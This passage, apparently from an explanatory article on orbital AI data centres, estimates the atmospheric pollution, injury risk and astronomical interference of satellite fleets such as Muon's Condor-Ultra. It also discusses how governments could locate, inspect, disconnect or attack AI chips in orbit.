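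| Condor-Ultras in orbit | Re-entries per year | Mass burning up per year | Aluminum oxide per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 38 tons | 4.5 tons |
| 1,000 | 125 | 188 tons | 22.5 tons |
| 4,000 | 500 | 750 tons | 90 tons |

Ferreira and colleagues estimate the total from all satellites that re-entered in 2022 at about 17 tons, so a fleet of a thousand Condor-Ultras would exceed that. Payloads would increase the mass by up to a quarter. A million SpaceX satellites of two tons each, replaced every five years, would leave about 48,000 tons a year, so even the largest Muon fleet would be a small part of the problem.

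SpaceX replies that reusable rockets reduce pollution per launch, and that it is working with the National Science Foundation to improve re-entry models. It also plans to time some re-entries so scientists can observe them. It asked for permission to dispose of certain satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere, but the FCC postponed its decision on the request.

Pieces of a large satellite can also reach the ground. The usual American standard allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone per re-entry. If every Condor-Ultra only just met that standard, a fleet of 1,000 would injure someone about once every 80 years, and a fleet of 4,000 about once every 20 years.

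### Telescopes

Satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across telescope images. Astronomers want them to be fainter than magnitude 7, about two and a half times dimmer than the faintest stars most people can see in a dark sky. SpaceX has adopted this limit as a goal for Starmind, but no rule requires it.

Meeting the goal is hard for a large satellite. To meet it at a distance of 700 kilometers, a satellite can send no more sunlight toward the telescope than a perfectly white, matte surface of 0.05 square meters, slightly smaller than a sheet of office paper. One broad face of Condor-Ultra's body is more than 400 times that size. SpaceX is testing ways to shade a satellite's body, panels and radiators or turn them away from observers. A data center could do the same, but a communications satellite has to keep its antenna pointed at the Earth, which limits how it can turn. Muon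 has not published a brightness target.

*Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy* (Borlaff et al., 2025) simulated 560,000 satellites and found that about 40% of the Hubble telescope's images would contain streaks. A thousand Condor-Ultras would be 1/560 of that number, so they would probably affect well under 1% of Hubble's images. Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits especially interfere with ground-based telescopes at twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids near the Sun.

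Computing satellites also emit infrared light that telescopes can detect, since a radiator at room temperature gives off most of its heat at wavelengths around 10 micrometers. SpaceX acknowledges this and says there is no widely accepted limit on these emissions. NASA has separately raised the concern that laser links could disturb sensitive instruments in space, including the star trackers that spacecraft use to find their orientation.

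The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the November approval. Smith reports that the society wants the FCC to protect optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency does.

### Could a government control AI chips in orbit?

Some proposals for governing AI depend on knowing where the most powerful chips are and what they are doing. Chips in orbit would be easier to locate, but their activity would be harder to monitor.

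Governments and amateurs track launches and satellites, so a company could hardly hide a large fleet. The size of the solar panels also limits how many chips a satellite can run. Anyone who saw 113 square meters of panels could estimate that they produce at most about 34 kilowatts, enough for 17 to 20 of Nvidia's newest chips. Observers could learn much less from looking at a warehouse on the ground. But they couldn't easily tell whether a satellite's power was going to AI chips or to a radar, and they couldn't tell which model was running.

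Inspectors can't visit a satellite, so governments would have to check the chips before launch, in the factory or at the launch site, and then rely on the operator's records or on monitoring built into the hardware. Nobody can seize the chips in orbit either, and a government can't send police to cut the electricity, as it could at a data center on the ground, because the satellite runs on solar power.

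The American government can order the operator to switch the satellite off. If the operator refused, the government could target the data link, since chips that can't communicate are of little use. If a Condor-Ultra relies on Starlink, the government could order SpaceX to disconnect it. Other governments would have far less control. If they couldn't persuade Washington to act, they could block the service on their own territory, jam the satellite's radio or attack the satellite.

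Forethought concludes that orbital data centers would be harder to steal from but easier to destroy. With no staff on site, a spy couldn't walk in and copy an AI model. But the ground stations and control centers would remain vulnerable. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through the network's ground systems. An anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, more than many of the satellites it could hit, but a reckless attacker could threaten a whole fleet by filling its orbit with debris.

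These issues aren't urgent, because Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centers to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 unless AI greatly speeds up the work. In its slow scenario, 1,095 Starship launches in 2031 would put about 4 gigawatts in orbit, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, orbital capacity reaches 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, but that would take more than 10,000 launches in a year, and Starship flew four times in 2026.

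Muon's share would be even smaller. Five hundred Condor-Ultras with ten chips each would use 10 megawatts, about 0.01% of the data center capacity outside China in 2026. Regulators have time to decide how to inspect such satellites, but they would have to inspect each one before launch.
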